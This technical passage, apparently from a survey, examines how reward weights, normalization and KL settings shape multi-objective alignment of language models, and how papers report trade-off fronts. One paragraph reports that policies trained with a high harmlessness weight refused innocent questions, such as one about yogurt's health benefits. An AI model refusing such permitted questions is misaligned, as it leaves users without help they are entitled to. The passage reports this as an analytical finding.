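When the front has gaps, the line may not intersect it. Gaudrie and colleagues then choose the point on the front closest to the line. They prove that rescaling doesn't change this choice either when there are two objectives, but it can when there are three. In their counterexample, where all objectives are minimized, (0.5, 0.55, 0.5) is closer to the line than (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), but multiplying the first two objectives by three makes the second point closer.

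*The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) selects a Pareto-optimal solution without measuring distance. For each solution, it calculates the fraction of the possible gain over a fallback point achieved on each objective, then selects the solution whose smallest fraction is largest. In the counterexample, the two points' smallest fractions are 0.45 and 0.4 in any units, so the method always selects the first point. If the fallback is the nadir, the method is the same as Tchebycheff scalarization with equal weights on rewards normalized by the ideal–nadir range. It also selects M from H, M and N.

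The rule therefore relies on the same extremes as range normalization. With only A, B and C, the centre is B. If someone also trains policy G from earlier, at (10, 0), the ideal point moves to (10, 4) and the nadir to (1, 0). A's smallest fraction is now 0.25 and B's is 0.22, so the rule selects A.

Because the nadir is hard to find, Gaudrie and colleagues estimate it from simulated fronts. They also prove that, where the front is continuous around the centre, a small error in the nadir moves the centre by less than the error. But when the choice is among separate models, a large change in the nadir can still switch which one is chosen, as the example with G shows.

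### Dynamic reward weighting

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but changes the weights during training. The second method of Lu and colleagues starts with equal weights and updates them at each step by

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i \exp\!\big(\eta\, I_i/\mu\big), \qquad I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

and then rescales them to sum to one. Here $\nabla J_i$ is the gradient for objective $i$, the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises that reward fastest. The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ set the size of the update. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points in the same direction as the others.

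The researchers used the same model, mathematics problems and three objectives as for their hypervolume-guided method. Each reward was either 0 or 1. The table gives the GRPO results, averaged over the non-dominated checkpoints from each training setup. Weights are listed in the order accuracy, conciseness, clarity.

| Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
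| Equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing during training | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The method shortened responses without losing accuracy. With REINFORCE, it did best on all three measures. With another algorithm, RLOO, it gave the shortest and clearest responses, but one fixed setting was more accurate (0.830 against 0.820).

However, training settings matter about as much as the method. In the paper's other experiment, which used a different learning-rate schedule and clipping rule, equal fixed weights with GRPO gave 687 tokens instead of 861. The method also did less well on other models. Lu and colleagues found limited gains on two models that lose accuracy when their answers are shorter. When Lu and Jiang later applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Base, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51.

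The final weights do not describe anyone's preferences. During training, the weight on conciseness fell from one third to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. Lu and colleagues attribute this to conciseness being easier to learn. The responses were still shorter than those from a model trained with a fixed conciseness weight of 0.375, so the lower weight did not make them less concise. Lu and colleagues intend the method for cases where nobody has specified preferences.

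The weights also depend on scale. If two objectives have perpendicular gradients of length 1, both have $I_i = 1$ and their weights stay equal. Doubling the first reward doubles its gradient and raises its $I_i$ to 4, so it gains weight in addition to the influence it already gets from its larger scores. In these experiments all the rewards had the same range, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The proof that the weights stay within bounds also assumes that the step sizes shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, so the weights may settle because the steps have become tiny, whether or not the objectives are in balance.

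### The rules compared

The table assumes that developers convert floors and fallbacks along with the rewards, and recompute ideal and nadir points, but leave the weights alone.

| Rule | Can it select unsupported points? | Does its choice survive rescaling one reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | No |
| Weighted Tchebycheff | Yes, all of them | No, unless the rewards are normalized first |
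| Constraint | Yes, all of them | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes, but not all from a fixed fallback | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes, but only one point for each fallback | Yes, except possibly when the closest-point version has three or more objectives |
| Dynamic weights, gradient-based | No guarantee | No |

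## What people mean when they state weights

People who choose the weights for a weighted sum usually think in terms of importance. Decision analysts, who use weighted sums to help people choose among options such as apartments or sites for power plants, faced this problem in the 1970s. They score each option on each attribute, such as rent or distance from work. By convention, the worst outcome on an attribute scores 0 and the best scores 100, as in min–max normalization.

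### The range rule

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, use apartments to explain why weights on such scores must depend on the range. Suppose a tenant values a $20 cut in rent as much as living 10 miles closer to work. If the available rents span $200 and the distances span 20 miles, the rent cut adds 10 points and the shorter commute adds 50, so rent needs five times the weight of distance for the two to count equally.

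Now suppose the most distant apartments are no longer available, so the distances span only 10 miles. Living 10 miles closer then earns 100 points, although the tenant values it the same as before.

| | 20-mile range, weights 5 and 1 | 10-mile range, weights 5 and 1 | 10-mile range, weights 5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 less rent | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 miles closer | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Halving the range of distance requires halving its unnormalized weight. If the weights are then rescaled to sum to one, the weight on distance falls from 1/6 to 1/11.

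If value rises evenly along each attribute, multiplying the range of attribute $i$ by $T_i$ also multiplies its unnormalized weight by $T_i$. This is the earlier conversion rule for rescaled rewards, with $1/T_i$ as the reward multiplier.

### Students who saw a range change

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people follow this rule. They taught 24 psychology students a method called SMART (simple multi-attribute rating technique), which gives the least important attribute a weight of 10 and the others multiples of that. The students weighted six attributes of five apartments and six of five sites for a natural gas plant, then repeated both tasks with a different range for one attribute. For example, break-ins per year ranged from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The students had instructions to take ranges into account.

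Four students could not follow the instructions. The other 20 gave 40 revised weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and 5 stayed the same. Only one of the 40 was correct, but the errors changed which option was favoured in only 3 cases. Many of the required changes were small, so ordinary inconsistency in the students' answers could have hidden some sensitivity to the range.

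A second experiment used a larger change and a simpler problem. The researchers showed 69 students three cars that differed in fuel mileage and heaviness, and told them that the experimenter considered mileage twice as important. The researchers then doubled the mileages, from 10–30 to 20–60 miles per gallon. Under the range rule, the ratio of the weights should rise from 2:1 to 4:1.

Of the 34 students who had the option of leaving the weights alone, 24 did so and five gave exactly the right answer. The other group read instructions that called for a change. Fourteen of them moved the weight on mileage in the wrong direction and seven in the right one, while 13 could not give weights that summed to one. (The published counts for this group add up to 36, although it had 35 students.)

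Some of the "wrong" answers may have been sensible. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves about 6.7 gallons of fuel per 100 miles, but going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A driver who cares about fuel costs should therefore give mileage less weight after the change. The experimenter scored every extra mile per gallon as equally valuable, but students may have relied on what they knew about cars.

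### Measuring how far people adjust

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted their weights too little. The shortfall was smaller when a regression procedure inferred the weights from people's overall judgments of the options than when people stated the ratios between weights directly.

They introduced the *range sensitivity index* to measure the adjustment. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives a formula for it, which we can write in terms of the odds $o(w) = w/(1-w)$:

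$$\text{RSI} = \frac{o(w_{\text{stated}}) - o(w_{\text{old}})}{o(w_{\text{required}}) - o(w_{\text{old}})}$$

The index is 0 if the weight stays the same and 1 if it changes by the required amount. If an attribute has a weight of 0.5 and its range halves, its odds should fall from 1 to 0.5, which means a weight of 1/3. Someone who lowers the weight only to 0.45 has an index of 0.36. The index is negative if the weight moves in the wrong direction. One student in the 1978 experiment should have raised a weight from 0.27 to 0.43 but lowered it to 0.23, for an index of about −0.20.

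Monat reports that von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three weighting methods in two experiments. In direct rating, people say how important an attribute is. In swing weighting, they say how much a move from its worst to its best level matters. In trade-off weighting, they say how much of one attribute they would give up for a gain in another. The table lists the index values Monat reports for Fischer's study and applies them to an attribute with an initial weight of 0.5 whose range is then halved.

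| Method | Index | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance ratings | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Trade-off weights | 0.63–0.78 | 0.38–0.41 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.33 |

Fischer's explanation is that people become more sensitive to ranges when a question makes them compare values across attributes. In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, Lin (2013) similarly found that swing and trade-off weights were more sensitive to the range than direct ratios were.

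### Did people already have a range in mind?

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt offered another explanation for their results. People can rank attributes by importance without seeing any options, so they may already have a plausible range in mind for each one. Someone who calls rent important may be thinking of rents across the whole city, and removing one expensive apartment from a list doesn't change that range. If so, the students' weights were reasonable, but the researchers had paired them with the wrong scale.

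If people have intuitive ranges in mind when they state weights, weights based on those ranges should predict their preferences better. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that these weights did no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Monat disputes the test because von Nitzsch and Weber did not ask people for the extremes of their own scales, so the "intuitive" ranges still depended on the options at hand.

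Monat proposes keeping importance weights as they are and changing the scales. A *local scale* runs from the worst to the best available option. A *global scale* runs between values a person considers terrible and excellent, whether or not any option reaches them. In one example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is best on everything except price, but a local scale treats the $200 between the cheapest and most expensive cars as the full range of price.

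| Adjustment of the weights | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | **7.0** |
| Index of 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | **5.1** |
| Full | 0.18 | **8.2** | 2.4 | 1.8 |

(Monat gives the Accord's unadjusted total as 0.3, but its weighted scores add up to 3.0.) The Cavalier still comes first even with the degree of adjustment that Fischer found for swing weights. If the price scale runs from $12,000 to $20,000 instead, the $200 difference covers only 2.5 percent of it, and the Accord wins with the same importance weights.

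Monat tested this approach on 42 university students and staff, using three similar cars priced around $23,000. Participants named terrible and excellent values for price and mileage, and rated the importance of each attribute without considering the three cars. The resulting scores ranked the Accord first, the Saturn second and the Cavalier third for every participant. Swing weights on local scales put the Cavalier above the Saturn for 14 percent of participants. A test with televisions had a similar result, but the two approaches did about equally well with guitars.

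These results support global scales less strongly than they appear to. Monat designed the tests around cases where local scales tend to fail, and decided which rankings counted as correct. Ranking the Cavalier above the Saturn isn't clearly a mistake, since the Cavalier is $100 cheaper, though it gets one mile per gallon less and scores one point lower on style. The worst price participants named also ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so the same weight on price could imply very different values per dollar.

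Monat questions whether swing weights belong on a global scale, because they might correct for the range twice. But a global scale only determines which outcomes score 0 and 10. Someone still has to compare the value of moving from 0 to 10 on one attribute with the value of moving from 0 to 10 on another. If an importance weight already reflects that comparison, it is a swing weight.

### Swing weighting for helpfulness and harmlessness

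UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends swing weighting and warns against deriving weights from importance alone. Its example is a family choosing a car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have little weight.

For a language model, a developer could show the ends of each reward's range with pairs of responses. Here is an invented example:

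| Reward and prompt | Worst end | Best end |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: removing red wine from a wool jumper | Vague advice to clean the jumper carefully (score −2) | Instructions to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and use wool detergent (score 6) |
| Harmlessness: cleaning a bathroom | Advice to mix two products that produce a toxic gas (score −1) | Advice to use one product alone, with a warning about mixing (score 1) |

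The responses in each pair should differ as little as possible on the other reward. Otherwise, the user would be judging two changes at once. The procedure is then:

1. Ask the user to imagine a model that gives the worst response in both pairs, and to choose which one to improve first. Suppose the user chooses harmlessness. Moving from its worst to its best response gets 100 points.
2. Ask how much the other improvement matters by comparison. Suppose the user gives helpfulness 40 points.
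3. Divide by the total. The weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are about (0.29, 0.71) if both rewards run from 0 to 1 between these ends.
4. To use the raw scores, divide the points by the ranges. Helpfulness gets 40/8 = 5 per point and harmlessness gets 100/2 = 50, so the raw weights are about (0.09, 0.91). Any KL coefficient also needs the conversion described earlier.

One point of harmlessness is now worth ten points of helpfulness. The answers imply that the whole improvement in helpfulness is worth 0.8 points of harmlessness. To check this, the developer can find two responses with that gap in harmlessness and ask the user whether the gap matters as much as the whole improvement in helpfulness. The developer could also use a response from the middle of each range to check whether equal steps in reward are equally valuable to the user.

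Suppose the developer later replaces the worst harmlessness example with a milder one that scores 0. The range halves, so the improvement in harmlessness should now get 50 points, and the normalized weights become about 0.44 for helpfulness and 0.56 for harmlessness. If the user still gives harmlessness 100 points and helpfulness 40, a point of harmlessness becomes worth 20 points of helpfulness instead of 10. Fischer's results suggest that many people would lower the harmlessness weight by too little, so it is safer to keep the original examples as the fixed ends of each range, which combines swing weighting with a global scale.

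Swing weighting has its own biases. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, asked university students to choose a mode of transport. They found that SMART and swing weighting produced different degrees of anchoring, the tendency to rely on the first number one encounters. Many people also find swing weighting harder. In Monat's car test, 67 percent of participants preferred giving importance weights and 21 percent preferred swing weights.

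### What this suggests about sliders for language models

Lee and colleagues give their model weights in its prompt, along with an instruction they wrote to explain them. According to the instruction, a higher weight means that the model should prioritize an objective "more strongly". The instruction describes helpfulness as a thorough, professional response with facts and details, and harmlessness as avoiding harmful, unsafe or unethical content. It gives no ranges for either.

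The experiments on range sensitivity concerned choices such as apartments and cars, often with students as participants, so they don't directly show how people set weights for a chatbot. But they make it doubtful that a slider labelled "importance" would track the range of a reward model. The 1978 students saw the ranges and were told to use them, and still mostly failed to adjust their weights correctly, whereas a user whose slider shows no range lacks the information needed to adjust.

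Showing the range may work better for rewards than it did for apartments. Monat describes six experiments published by Beattie and Baron in 1991, only one of which showed that weights depended on the range. That experiment used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not relate to anything they already knew. Reward-model scores are similarly unfamiliar, so people might take more account of their ranges. But example responses make the scores more familiar, and people may then rely on a general idea of how important safety is.

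No published study appears to have tested this directly by changing the range of a reward and asking users of a language model to restate their weights. The closest is *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed data from 1,396 people. Participants first rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100, then scored responses from 21 language models. The study did not vary the range of any quality, but it compared what people called important with what they rewarded.

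The result depended on how the researchers measured each quality. When they used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, people who considered a quality more important did not detectably reward it more. The average effect was 0.08 points on a 100-point rating scale. When the researchers used other participants' impressions of how well each model did on that quality, the effect was 0.93 points and clearly above zero. So the importance ratings were informative, but mostly about perceived qualities that the simple text measures missed. A reward model could miss those qualities too, and then stating its range would not be enough to make the weight match what the user meant.

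Specific requests were more informative about specific features. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings. Adding stated priorities to a model that predicted which responses people would prefer did not detectably improve its accuracy. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that people's rankings of features were a poor guide to their actual preferences.

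The importance ratings also show why a developer shouldn't copy them into a weighted sum. On average, participants gave helpfulness 89.6 and safety 80.5, which would become weights of about 0.53 and 0.47. If a developer applied these weights to the raw scores in the swing-weighting example, the full range of helpfulness would count about 4.5 times as much as the full range of harmlessness, and nothing in the ratings suggests that participants wanted this.

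A slider can still be useful if people see its effects. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 participants adjusted a chatbot's personality on eight dimensions and could see how its responses changed. A user can move such a slider until the responses seem right, without knowing what the number means. But the setting applies only to that version of the chatbot.

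## Comparing and reporting weights and trade-off curves

Readers can compare the weights in two papers only if both report their reward scaling and KL penalty strength. Six papers from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how much of this they report.

Two of the six papers handle weights unusually. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) steers a fixed model while it generates text and uses the model's own probabilities as rewards. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) has the training algorithm set the weights. The other four are by Lee and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (on Meta-Aligner) and Liu and colleagues (on Preference Orchestrator).

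Some of these papers rerun older methods as baselines. Rewarded Soups (Rame et al., 2023) trains one specialist model per objective and averages their parameters. Multi-objective decoding (Shi et al., 2024) averages the specialists' next-token scores instead.

### What six papers state

| Experiment | Reward models | Normalization and its data | Weights | β | Plotted axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
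| Lee and colleagues | Five named models | None | Sum to one | 0.2, then adaptive; KL reached not stated | Average raw rewards |
| Rewarded Soups, rerun by Lee and colleagues | The same five | None | Sum to one; mix parameters | Same settings | Average raw rewards |
| Kim and colleagues, mathematics | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B; a brevity rule | Min–max with stated constants; 500 held-out prompts | Sum to one | 0.01 | Worst shortfall in weighted reward, by number of policies |
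| Kim and colleagues, HelpSteer prompts | Four outputs of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Z-scores; 2,000 responses from the base model | Sum to one | 0 | Same as for mathematics |
| Multi-objective decoding, rerun by Kim and colleagues | Five named models | Min–max, for evaluation; policies at 100 weight vectors; constants not stated | Sum to one; mix next-token scores | Specialists' values not stated | Same as for mathematics |
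| Xu and colleagues | Six, by label only | Not stated | Sum to one | No KL penalty on the policy | Average test rewards |
| Liu and colleagues | Six for summaries and chat, four for general instructions | Not in the main text | Sum to one | No value in the main text | Average test rewards, with the weight printed on each point |
| Luo and colleagues | The model's own log-probabilities | None in the reward formula | Sum to one, then change during generation | Cancels when the method merges probabilities | Scores from two other reward models |
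| He and Maghsudi | Models for sentiment, humor and harmlessness; a length reward | Not in the main text | Chosen by the algorithm; baseline's weights not in the main text | No value in the main text | Reward over training |

Six papers are too few to show what is typical of the field, but they do show which omissions matter.

Kim and colleagues give the fullest account of their normalization. In the mathematics task, they print the formula and its constants, and keep the constants the same for every weight vector, policy and random seed. In the HelpSteer experiment, they also state that all their approximation results refer to the standardized rewards.

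Even so, "min–max" has two meanings in their paper. In the mathematics task, the range covers individual responses, while in the decoding experiments it covers the average rewards of whole policies. Averages vary less than individual responses, so the range across policies is narrower for the same reward.

The decoding experiments also use each weight twice. In decoding, the weight sets a specialist's share of the next-token scores, and the effect of that share depends on the reward scale and β used to train the specialist. The evaluation then multiplies a min–max score by the same weight. The policy decoded at (0.7, 0.3) may therefore not be the best available policy by the paper's own measure at those weights. This doesn't invalidate the results, because Kim and colleagues compare against what the available procedure achieves at each weight, but it makes the weights harder to interpret.

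Lee and colleagues start with a KL coefficient of 0.2, which an adaptive controller changes during training to steer the divergence toward a target of 3. They report neither the later values of the coefficient nor the divergence that training reached.

#### Weights computed from scores

During training, the methods of Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use a small network to choose weights for each prompt. Its targets come from the reward scores of a response:

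$$w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp(r_l/\tau)}$$

In this formula, even an offset changes the weights. Suppose a response scores 1 on both objectives, and $\tau$ is 0.5, the value that Xu and colleagues recommend. The weights are then equal, but adding 1 to every score from the first reward model changes them to 0.88 and 0.12. The shifted reward model still predicts the same human preferences, because the offset cancels when two responses are compared.

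Xu and colleagues describe $\tau$ as a way to balance the scales of different reward models. But dividing every score by the same $\tau$ doesn't change the ratio between two scales. When they took training weights directly from the scores, the results were worse than with random weights. They attribute this to the limits of static weights, but arbitrary offsets in the scores could also have contributed.

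#### Weights and plots in different units

Luo and colleagues define the reward for an objective as $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is a token's probability when the prompt describes that objective, divided by its probability without the description. A user's weight therefore acts as an exponent on a probability. The trade-off plot shows scores from two separate reward models for helpfulness and humor, so it doesn't show the exchange rate between the rewards that the weights multiply.

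The weights also change as the response grows, so the user sets only their initial values. The method multiplies each initial weight by $\exp(-\hat R_k/\tau)$, where $\hat R_k$ is the reward accumulated so far, and rescales the results to sum to one. With equal initial weights and $\tau = 1$, accumulated rewards of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

He and Maghsudi compare their method with a fixed weighted sum. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the weighted sum made responses longer but hardly funnier, which they attribute to the fixed weights. The main text doesn't give those weights or the formula for the length reward. If length scores varied much more than humor scores, equal weights would favour length, so a difference in scale could also explain the result.

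Their own method also depends on scale. For each response, it chooses the weights that bring the weighted advantage closest to zero. If the two advantages are 1 and 3, all the weight goes to the first objective. Multiplying the first reward by 10 turns the advantages into 10 and 3, and all the weight moves to the second.

### Converting weights between papers

Readers can convert two papers' weights to a common scale if the papers' reward functions differ only by known multipliers and offsets, and if both papers state β. The reference policy and prompts should also match for the converted weights to describe comparable training.

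The table applies the earlier conversion formula to Kim and colleagues' mathematics task with equal weights. The second group, which is invented, normalizes the same two reward functions with z-scores.

| Helpfulness, brevity | Kim and colleagues | Invented group |
|---|---|---|
| Divide raw scores by | 36.44, 0.73 (ranges) | 4, 0.2 (standard deviations) |
| Stated weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 |
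| Stated β | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Weights on raw scores | 0.020, 0.980 | 0.070, 0.930 |
| β for those weights | 0.0143 | 0.0233 |
| Raw weight ÷ β | 1.4, 68 | 3.0, 40 |

For the first column, dividing the weights by the ranges gives 0.0137 and 0.685, which sum to 0.699. Dividing both results and β by 0.699 gives the converted values.

Relative to brevity, the second group values a raw point of helpfulness about 3.7 times as much as Kim and colleagues do, although the stated weights suggest a smaller difference, with a ratio of 1.5 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. The last row also includes the effect of the KL penalty, and it shows that, per raw point, the second group's training pushes about twice as hard toward helpfulness and about 40 percent less hard toward brevity.

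#### Constants outside the weighted sum

Kim and colleagues give a response a fixed total reward of −1 if it reaches the length limit before finishing. This penalty replaces the weighted sum, so it has to be converted along with the weights. On the min–max scale, a response at the bottom of both ranges scores 0, one unit above the penalty. On the raw scale with the converted weights, that response scores about −0.50 and the equivalent penalty is about −1.93.

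If someone converted the weights and β but left the penalty at −1, unfinished responses would be penalized only about a third as much as intended. An offset cancels only if it applies to every response, and this penalty applies only to unfinished ones.

Converting β also assumes that the algorithm doesn't divide the total reward by its standard deviation within each group of responses. For this task, Kim and colleagues describe only centring the rewards. If the algorithm does divide, the weights still need converting, but β should stay the same.

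#### The closest pair in the audit

Lee and colleagues use the same three published models as Kim and colleagues to score helpfulness, harmlessness and humor in a chat task. The weights still can't be converted, because Kim and colleagues don't report the minima and maxima or the specialists' β for that task.

The humor scores may also differ. Lee and colleagues use the humor classifier's logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability. Kim and colleagues name the same classifier but don't specify which output they use. If they use the probability, no multiplier and offset would convert one set of scores to the other, because the relationship between logits and probabilities is nonlinear.

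### When "the same" objective has two reward models

If two papers measure helpfulness with different reward models, their weights generally can't be converted from one to the other. Conversion would require one model's scores to equal the other's times a positive constant, plus an offset that can differ by prompt. This is impossible if the models rank any two responses to the same prompt in opposite orders.

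Xu and colleagues, for example, score summary quality with two reward models trained on different collections of human preferences. They treat the models as separate objectives and plot the trade-off between them. Liu and colleagues also use two such models, and their method scores 0.95 on one and 2.12 on the other when it balances both equally with faithfulness.

Lee and colleagues trained with two objectives, summary quality and faithfulness, then replaced the reward model for summary quality and trained again. Different weights had produced a range of trade-offs with the first quality model, but every weight produced nearly the same responses with the second. The two quality models had looked interchangeable beforehand because each ranked pairs of responses the same way as the faithfulness model about 44 percent of the time.

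In another test, Lee and colleagues found that policies trained with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a different harmlessness model gave them negative ones. The difference in sign is weak evidence of disagreement between the models, because the zero point is arbitrary. But on that dataset, increasing the weight on harmlessness also lowered the second model's scores, which a different zero point can't explain.

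A researcher can score both papers' saved responses with the same reward model. This makes the trade-off curves comparable, but not the weights, because each weight still refers to the reward model used in training.

### Measures of a front depend on units

Papers often reduce a trade-off curve to one number, such as its hypervolume, and rank methods by that number. With most of these numbers, rescaling one reward can change the ranking.

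Suppose method P produces three policies with average rewards of (2, 4), (5, 3) and (9, 0), and method Q produces three with (0, 8), (4, 4) and (6, 0). The table compares the methods before and after we multiply the first reward by 10. Bold marks the better value, and a longer curve counts as better.

| Measure | P | Q | P, reward 1 × 10 | Q, reward 1 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (−2, −2), with the reference point rescaled too | 47 | **48** | 470 | **480** |
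| Hypervolume from (−2, −2), with the reference point fixed | 47 | **48** | **362** | 300 |
| Average distance to a reference front | 2.87 | **2.41** | **13.6** | 15.3 |
| Spacing variation | 0.23 | **0.12** | **0.14** | 0.33 |
| Longest gap ÷ shortest gap | 1.58 | **1.26** | **1.34** | 1.97 |
| Length of the curve | 8.2 | **10.1** | **70.1** | 60.6 |

Rescaling the reference point along with the rewards preserves the hypervolume ranking, because every width, and so every area, grows by the same factor. If the reference point stays at −2 on the first axis, the strip between −2 and 0 doesn't grow. Q gets more of its area from that strip, so it falls behind.

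The other measures use straight-line distances, which combine differences in one reward with differences in another. One of them averages the distance from each point on the reference front, here (0, 9), (6, 5) and (10, 0), to the method's nearest policy. After rescaling, the first reward accounts for nearly all of each distance. This dependence on scale also affects the spacing results for SURF.

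#### A third method can change the order

For each objective, Lee and colleagues set the hypervolume reference point at the lowest reward that any compared method obtained, minus a tenth of the observed range. The point moves with the rewards, so rescaling one of them doesn't change the ranking.

However, the reference point depends on which methods the comparison includes. With only P and Q, the rule puts it at (−0.9, −0.8), and Q leads 28.7 to 28.5. If we add a method whose only policy scores (3, −2), the reference point moves to (−0.9, −3) and P leads 50.3 to 43.9, although neither P nor Q has changed and both have policies that dominate the new one.

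When every policy of one method is dominated by some policy of another, hypervolume gives the same ranking for any scale and any reference point below both fronts. The ranking is less reliable when results are close. On summarization, Lee and colleagues' method has a hypervolume of 1.478, against 1.470 for the runner-up, with a standard deviation of 0.111 across five runs. A different reference point might reverse that order. On the two chat comparisons, the method's lead is much larger.

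One alternative is to use the reference policy's average rewards as the reference point. This point rescales with the rewards and doesn't depend on which other methods are in the comparison. But any policy worse than the reference policy on one objective then adds no area, even if it is much better on the others.

#### Averages over weights

Lee and colleagues also average the weighted reward over all the weights they test. Suppose humor contributes 0.2 and helpfulness 1.0 to one method's average, while they contribute 0.5 and 0.6 to another's. The first method leads by 1.2 to 1.1. If we multiply the humor reward by 10 and keep the same weights, the second leads by 5.6 to 3.0.

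Choosing which weights to average over also means choosing a scale, because eleven weights evenly spaced on min–max rewards are not evenly spaced on raw rewards. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics task, the midpoint of the min–max weights corresponds to a weight of only 0.02 on raw helpfulness, so half of an even sweep of min–max weights would fall below 0.02 on the raw scale.

Kim and colleagues measure how far a small set of policies falls short of the best weighted reward, both in points and as a percentage. The percentage depends on where the reward scale puts zero. If the best policy scores 0.80 and the nearest available one scores 0.76, the shortfall is 5 percent. Adding 1 to every reward lowers the percentage to 2.2, although the difference in points is still 0.04.

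### A reporting convention

The following items would let readers convert weights where a conversion exists, and recompute the usual measures in other units.

| What to report | Why readers need it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reward models, with the mean and spread of each raw reward under the reference policy | A name such as "helpfulness" doesn't identify a scale | Lee and colleagues name the models and the output they use; the need for means and spreads follows from the algebra |
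| The normalization formula, its constants and the data behind them | "Min–max" can refer to many different scales | Kim and colleagues do this for mathematics |
| The weights on normalized rewards and on raw rewards | The raw weights give the exchange rate directly | Follows from the conversion formula |
| β and the KL divergence that training reached | β is in units of reward, but the divergence isn't | Kim and colleagues state β; the need for the divergence follows from the algebra |
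| The single-objective endpoints and the reference policy, on the plot | They show the available range and what training gained | Lee and colleagues plot the endpoints, and in one test the starting model |
| The hypervolume reference point, as numbers | Readers can recompute the area after a change of units | Lee and colleagues state their rule; the need for numbers follows from the examples above |
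| The average raw rewards at each weight, in a table | They show what a user who states that weight gets | Liu and colleagues do this for equal weights |
| A rerun with one reward rescaled, and the weights and β converted to match | It checks that the conversion works in the actual training code | Follows from the conversion formula |

Most of this fits in a few lines. The entry for equal weights in Kim and colleagues' mathematics task would give the two ranges, the 500 prompts, the raw weights of (0.020, 0.980) and the two values of β. It would also need the average rewards and the divergence that training reached.

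The KL divergence is particularly useful because it depends only on the probabilities that two models assign to responses, so readers can compare it between papers with different rewards if the reference policy and prompts are the same. When β is adaptive, as in Lee and colleagues' method, the divergence is also more informative than the starting value of β. If all the rewards were 10 times larger, the controller would tend to raise β until the divergence returned to its target.

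A table of rewards should give the weights as numbers, because even "equal weights" can be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues compare methods at equal weights, first with two objectives (one half each) and then with three (one third each), so the training objectives differ. Yet the weighted-sum baseline has the same scores for summary quality and faithfulness in both comparisons, 0.78 and −0.66. Its harmlessness and helpfulness scores in the chat task also match. The simplest explanation is that one trained model appears in both comparisons, but readers can't tell from the label which weights it was trained with.

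#### Why a rerun is worth the cost

In theory, multiplying a reward by 10 and converting the weights and β to compensate leaves the best policy unchanged, but training code can depend on the reward's scale in other places.

Lee and colleagues' implementation, for example, learns to predict each raw reward separately, using parts of the network that share most of their parameters with the policy. It adds the squared prediction errors without applying the preference weights. If one reward becomes 10 times larger, its squared errors become 100 times larger and can dominate the updates to the shared parameters. Converting the preference weights doesn't correct this, so the rerun could end with a different policy.

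The comparison needs several random seeds, because two runs differ even with identical settings, but it doesn't need to cover every weight. In Lee and colleagues' setup, one rerun at a single weight would take about nine GPU hours.

A second rerun could rescale the reward but keep the original weights and β. This would show how much the policy at a stated weight changes when someone changes the reward's units and forgets to convert the weights and β to match.

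### When the front is enough

These details are largely unnecessary for comparing coverage when one method's front lies clearly outside another's, as long as both curves use the same reward models and the difference in KL divergence is acceptable.

A user who states a weight can't choose a policy from the Pareto front, so it also matters which policy each weight returns. When Xu and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context on harmlessness and humor, it scored very well at weights of 0.5 and 0.6, but then its curve turned back inward. They report that raising an objective's weight sometimes lowered that objective's score. A plot of only the non-dominated policies would omit the points that show this.

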